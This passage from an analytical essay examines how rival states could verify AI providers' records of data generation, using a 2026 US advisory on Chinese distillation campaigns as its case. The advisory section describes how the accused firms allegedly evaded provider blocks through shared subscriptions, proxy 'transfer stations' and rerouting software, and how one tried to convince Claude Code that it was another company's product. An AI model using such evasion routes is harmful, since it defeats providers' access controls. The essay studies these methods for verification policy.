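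The verifier would then need the right to check some of the numbers, which would reduce privacy, though the loss can be small. Rerunning 300 of the tutoring company's 8 million answers would expose about 0.004% of the text, and only to a sealed machine. By comparison, the New York court ordered OpenAI to hand 20 million chats to the opposing side's lawyers and experts. A company selling algebra lessons could probably accept the smaller disclosure. A hospital might object to releasing even 300 synthetic patient records, and for customers like that the sealed machine would have to be located at the hospital.

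## Whether rival states could trust provider-supplied records

A sealed machine that checks 300 of the tutoring company's answers still has to get those answers from the provider. If the provider is American and the verifier Chinese, or vice versa, the verifier has reason to doubt the provider's records because the provider must obey a rival government, may share that government's aims, holds the keys that sign the records, and can leave out any job it wants to hide.

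### How serious each doubt is

Washington and Beijing can both compel companies on their own territory, so a rival state has good reason to doubt the records those companies supply. But the same power makes a reporting duty enforceable. The New York court could order OpenAI to keep its logs only because OpenAI is subject to American courts, and the publishers suing the company allege that it kept deleting them anyway. A rival therefore has to consider both whether the company is honest and what its government has ordered it to do.

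Shared aims are less certain. A provider mostly wants customers and little paperwork, and it has reason to understate its own generation and overstate what a foreign competitor took from it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September 2026. A Chinese official should look for exaggeration in American records about Moonshot and for gaps in those about OpenAI.

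The problem with signing keys is the easiest to fix. A signature shows only that somebody with the key approved the statement. A government could order a false signature, a thief could produce one, and a provider caught lying could blame a thief. Daily commitments would settle most such disputes, because a record that didn't match that day's top hash would be rejected regardless of who signed it. A sealed meter that creates its own key and never releases it would remove the provider's control over signing.

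None of these repairs deals with omission. Only evidence from outside the provider can expose a missing job.

### The American advisory of September 2026

Governments have already argued over records of this kind. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that these companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

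The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and reached the models through cloud companies, resellers and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations". They also allegedly used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and tested the answers they received for signs that a provider had tampered with them.

The agencies don't explain how they know. American providers could have seen the shared subscriptions and which models each account used, so the agencies' case probably rests partly on provider data. But the providers could hardly have seen the tests, which the companies would have run on their own computers. The agencies' knowledge of the tests suggests they had another source, perhaps intelligence.

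The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but give no token totals, account details or log entries. "Billions" could mean 2 billion or 900 billion. If the six companies had taken 1 billion tokens each, none would have reached even the 5-billion-token reporting threshold discussed earlier. A small total would not clear the companies, because developers need far less text for the last stages of training than for the first.

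U.S. agencies think the Chinese government probably knew that U.S. AI models were being distilled. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies describe the practice as something Beijing's leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. Token logs could not show whether a government had directed distillation or only encouraged it, a distinction that would matter a great deal under an agreement between states.

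### What an outsider could check

Anyone can compare the agencies' lists with public release dates and licences.

| What the agencies say | What is public | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 | V3 came out in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 | The claim can't be right for the original V3 and R1 |
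| Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 | A Moonshot employee says that Fable 5 became public on 1 July 2026 and K3 on 15 July | Fable 5 could have supplied only late training data, unless Moonshot had earlier access |
| Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI published this model's weights under a licence that doesn't restrict use of its output | This item needn't involve unauthorised access |
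| Moonshot distilled both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana | These are two names for one Google model | One model appears twice |

The DeepSeek entry is the most serious problem. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025. That would explain much of the list, but "mid-2025" would still be wrong for a model released in late September. Or they may have listed every model that certain accounts ever used. A mistake like this shows how little a reader can verify without dated entries, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek took nothing.

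*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, and that outside experts complained that American officials had offered no evidence. Xian's timeline refutes the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's output alone, but Moonshot could still have used that output in a last round of training. Training a model with 104 billion active parameters, like the later K3.1 Pro, on 5 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A thousand H100s at half their peak speed could finish that in less than two hours.

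Watermarks can't decide the matter either, because Anthropic began marking Claude's text only in August, after K3 came out.

If American providers had given both governments daily hashes of their logs since 2024, OpenAI could open the disputed entries and Chinese experts could confirm that nobody had fabricated them for the dispute. The experts would still not know who had sent the prompts. If a request came through a transfer station, it would be logged under the proxy's account. The text of a prompt might point to a company. The agencies claim, for example, that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. But an American provider's own staff could have sent such prompts through a proxy, and the log entries would be equally genuine.

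The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" for customers suspected of distillation, which would make provider records harder to believe. Such a customer would pay for a strong model's answers and receive worse ones, while the bill and perhaps the log still listed the strong model. A verifier who reran the requests would get different answers and could not tell whether the provider had lied about the model or followed its government's advice. An agreement would have to require providers to record every deliberate alteration, or forbid alterations for declared jobs.

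### The answers from Beijing and the companies

China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing Chinese AI to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters' questions.

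According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said the distillation charge had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of tying a few companies' interests to national security. It also objected to the broad geographic restrictions in some American AI companies' user agreements. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" but promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

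Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the Foreign Ministry disputed none of the particulars, including the list of models and the account of how the requests travelled. That is a fair criticism, but to prove that it had not used Fable 5's output, Moonshot would have had to open its training data to people the NSA believed, and no American company would do the same for Beijing.

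According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already made the accusation earlier in the year against Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If the agencies relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs, the company and government accusations amount to a single piece of evidence.

### Arrangements that could replace trust

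Several arrangements would reduce how much a state has to trust a rival's provider. The table applies them to a declared job like the tutoring company's.

| Arrangement | What it could establish | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by provider and customer | Both report the same job | That they haven't agreed on a false story |
| A joint secretariat | Both states' records get the same scrutiny | That the records include every job |
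| Meters that both states inspect | How long the chips worked and how much power they used | That no chips run outside the meters |
| A mutually verified data centre | The declared teacher wrote the sampled answers | That the log is complete |
| A state's own intelligence | Large sites that the rival didn't declare | Other governments must trust the accuser |

Declarations from both provider and customer are most useful when the two are under different governments, because neither government controls both accounts. But cross-border jobs may be rare, since American companies restrict their services in China and each side prefers its own models. If an American company buys a dataset from an American provider, both forms Beijing receives come from the same jurisdiction. Honest errors would add confusion, as they do in the chemical trade.

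In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which two rival states must declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would compare companies' records with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. However, two equal partners can deadlock, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's staff have faced the problem of having to wait for a member state to act.

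Even if both states can inspect the meters, they may fear a hidden backdoor. Dismantling a random sample would reduce that fear. Suppose the American side supplies 100 identical meters and Chinese inspectors randomly pick 50 to take apart before installing the rest. If five of the 100 contain a backdoor, the inspectors have a 97% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 50%, so the maker would still risk public embarrassment. Installed meters would also need seals to guard against later tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power and network meters that could be added to existing hardware and report remotely. Such meters can't show what the chips were calculating.

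In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and software both states have checked and which runs calculations on each side's secrets without revealing them. For generation, it would serve as the sealed machine that reruns sampled answers. It could be small. A server with eight H100s has enough memory for the tutoring company's teacher model and, at half its peak speed, could rerun 300 answers from each of 1,000 jobs like that company's in a little over two days.

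Harack and colleagues pair this centre with simple verification devices inside ordinary data centres. A generation rule would need both, because the centre tests records that a provider hands over, while the devices would produce evidence that the provider had not selected. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on several worst-case assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites.

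Other experts' estimates of what verification hardware between states would require range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The Board suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, but says self-reporting can't replace outside checks.

A state can gather intelligence without its rival's cooperation, but Harack and colleagues consider it of limited use for monitoring computations. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside were used to answer students' questions or to generate 500 billion tokens of proofs. Intelligence is also hard to share, because publishing the evidence could expose how it was obtained. The American agencies may have had excellent reasons for their accusations, but without that evidence a reader in Delhi or Brasília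 has only their word.

### Better assurance exposes more secrets

Daley argues that improving verification can make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Neither side had calculated its number from what inspectors needed. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were hard to verify.

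Monitoring AI could produce the same dispute repeatedly. A state that fears spying restricts what its rival can see, which leaves the rival with doubts. Politicians who dislike the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data, including data the rival stored years ago.

Rival states would find it harder to trust records of generation than records of training. Daley defends limits on training partly because a frontier run visibly requires chips, power and coordination on an industrial scale, whereas a generation job looks like ordinary service to users. Governments could also disagree about measurement error. One might accept a 5% error in measuring a site's chip work, while another could call the same error proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and technical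 evidence alone would not settle the dispute.

Reporting less data wouldn't fully protect confidential information. If each state reported one of three output ranges every month for 40 data centres, each state's reports would contain less than 100 bytes of information a year, but a sudden jump at one company's sites could still reveal an upcoming model.

Daley's first answer is "filterability", meaning that every channel should carry only one agreed claim, and the inspected state should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. The yes-or-no output of a mutually verified data centre comes close to this. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. No rule on the cooperative channels can stop a state from combining their output with intelligence it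 gathers itself.

Daley also wants both sides to test monitoring methods before they take up fixed positions. They would agree on which cheating methods to consider, let independent groups repeat the tests, and publish error ranges while keeping the details secret. A group of scientific experts did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley admits that these measures would slow the loop without breaking it.

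A more modest agreement may help more. In Daley's imagined treaty, each side promises only not to surprise the other, which leaves more room for error than a cap does. A generation rule that only requires reports has the same advantage, since a missed job doesn't by itself break a limit on training. But a state that expects a lasting lead has little reason to give warning. The warning must also arrive before a developer has trained and copied a student model, because later evidence is, in Daley's phrase, "information, not a warning".

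### What a state could believe on the records alone

Some claims need less checking because the party making them has a reason not to make them. The Chinese and American governments already reason this way. China's Commerce Ministry cites American companies' own research reports as proof that those companies distil Chinese models, which no American company gains much by admitting. American agencies reject DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, which makes DeepSeek look good, because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

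If an American provider declares that it generated 500 billion tokens for its own next model, Beijing can probably believe that it generated at least that many. But the declaration is weak evidence that it generated no more, which is what Beijing would need to know to verify a limit. A state might also overstate its early figures to hide later growth. The capacity of its known chips restricts how much it could plausibly overstate, but still leaves a lot of room.

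Without inspections, a rival could also check whether declarations stay consistent over time with chip purchases, electricity use, published datasets and what departing employees say. If independent evidence had a 2% chance of exposing a particular lie each month, the chance of exposure would be 22% after one year and 52% after three. That risk could deter a government that cares about its reputation. It would do little to stop a single secret job, since the tutoring company's student model trains in just over a day.

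If a state leaves the same data centre out of every declaration, starting with the first, comparing the declarations will not reveal the omission. The first declaration therefore needs the most outside checking, and checks on later ones could rely more on comparison with it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed in writing

Talks between the United States and China have not covered records. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, about two weeks after the American agencies published their accusations.

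The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American fact sheet on that visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI). The passage announces an SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. It contains no duty to declare anything, no threshold and no means of verification.

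Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI communication channel between the two countries, or what each side would have to tell the other. A fact sheet is one government's account of a meeting, and neither side has to sign it. Beijing did not immediately comment on the fact sheet, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

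Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a clear difference between the two over international rules. A duty to report generation to a foreign verifier would be such a rule.

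The two governments may also want different things from a dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of earlier AI talks and treated AI as a matter of security and risk. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Exchanging test hashes, which reveal nothing about the logs behind them, might suit both purposes. Either government could also use the incident channel to ask privately about a suspicious account before publishing an accusation, though neither has announced plans to do so.
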